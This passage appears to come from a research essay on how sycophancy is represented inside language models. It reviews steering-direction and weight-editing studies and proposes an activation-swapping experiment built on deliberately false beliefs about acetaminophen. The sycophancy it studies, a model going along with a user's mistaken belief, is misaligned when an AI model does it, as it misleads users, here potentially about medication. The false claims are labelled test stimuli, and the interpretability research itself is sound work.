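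Sycophancy may therefore be one thing in some models and several in others. The answer also depends on the contrast used, since Pandey's opinion direction was nearly unrelated to the factual one even in a smaller Gemma model. Baez and colleagues caution that subtle differences between their datasets may have influenced the results. They also took the activations at the end of the reply, so their directions might partly encode that the model has just given in. The user holds the disputed view whether or not the model gives in, so the contrast cancels out the user's belief here too.

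Noël, in *Belief Without Justification*, makes a much more local claim, that a single weight matrix in one MLP mediates sycophancy in ten of eleven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each part detects one pattern $v_i$ in its input and writes another, $u_i$, to its output, with strength $\sigma_i$. Noël found that shrinking the dominant parts of this one matrix reduced sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points. Amplifying them increased sycophancy on otherwise neutral inputs by 18 points. The edit failed on Mistral-7B-v0.3, where many parts contributed, as Noël had predicted from the structure of its weights.

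This is compatible with a role for attention heads. If heads bring the user's option to the last token and an MLP then favours it, disabling either would reduce agreement. A useful test would be whether the edited models also respond less to a reliable textbook, as Llama and Qwen did after Shapira and colleagues pruned a thousand weights. If amplifying the matrix produces agreement from neutral inputs, the matrix may promote compliance in general, which could make the model go along with a user's belief without representing that belief.

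### Swapping the believer

What these experiments leave out is a state that ties a particular claim to the user. The probe for a user's stance on honey and similar topics came closer, but steering with it had no reliable effect. To isolate such a state, researchers could keep the people, the claims and their truth the same, and change only who believes what. Both claims should be false, so that a truth signal can't tell them apart. For example:

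- First conversation: "I think acetaminophen is another name for aspirin. My mother thinks it's another name for ibuprofen."
- Second conversation: "My mother thinks acetaminophen is another name for aspirin. I think it's another name for ibuprofen."

Acetaminophen is paracetamol, so everyone is wrong in both. The researchers would then ask which packet the user will pick up if a nurse tells them to take acetaminophen, which one the mother will pick up, and what acetaminophen really is. They would ask each question separately, and start with a model that gets all three right. Next they would copy a candidate state, such as the output of the opinion heads, from the second conversation into the first. The answers should depend on what that state carries:

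| Copied state | The user picks up | The mother picks up | Acetaminophen is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Aspirin | Ibuprofen | Paracetamol |
| "The user is wrong" | Aspirin | Ibuprofen | Paracetamol |
| An answer for the model to adopt | Aspirin | Ibuprofen | Ibuprofen |
| What the user believes | Ibuprofen | Ibuprofen | Paracetamol |

If the state recorded both people's beliefs, the mother's packet should also change to aspirin. The design would also work if the state is only a pointer. The user's claim comes second in the second conversation, and a pointer to the second claim would pick out ibuprofen in the first conversation too.

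Another version could test whether the model represents the user's attitude by having the user in the second conversation only wonder whether acetaminophen is ibuprofen. Copying the model's state from that conversation should make its prediction of what the user will pick up less certain.

To test whether the state is connected to sycophancy, the researchers would repeat the experiment on conversations in which the model has accepted the user's mistake and says that acetaminophen is aspirin. If copying in a user's belief that acetaminophen is ibuprofen makes the model say ibuprofen instead, its agreement depends on the belief it attributes to the user. If the model now predicts that the user will pick up the ibuprofen but still says that acetaminophen is aspirin, it attributes the belief to the user but agrees for some other reason.
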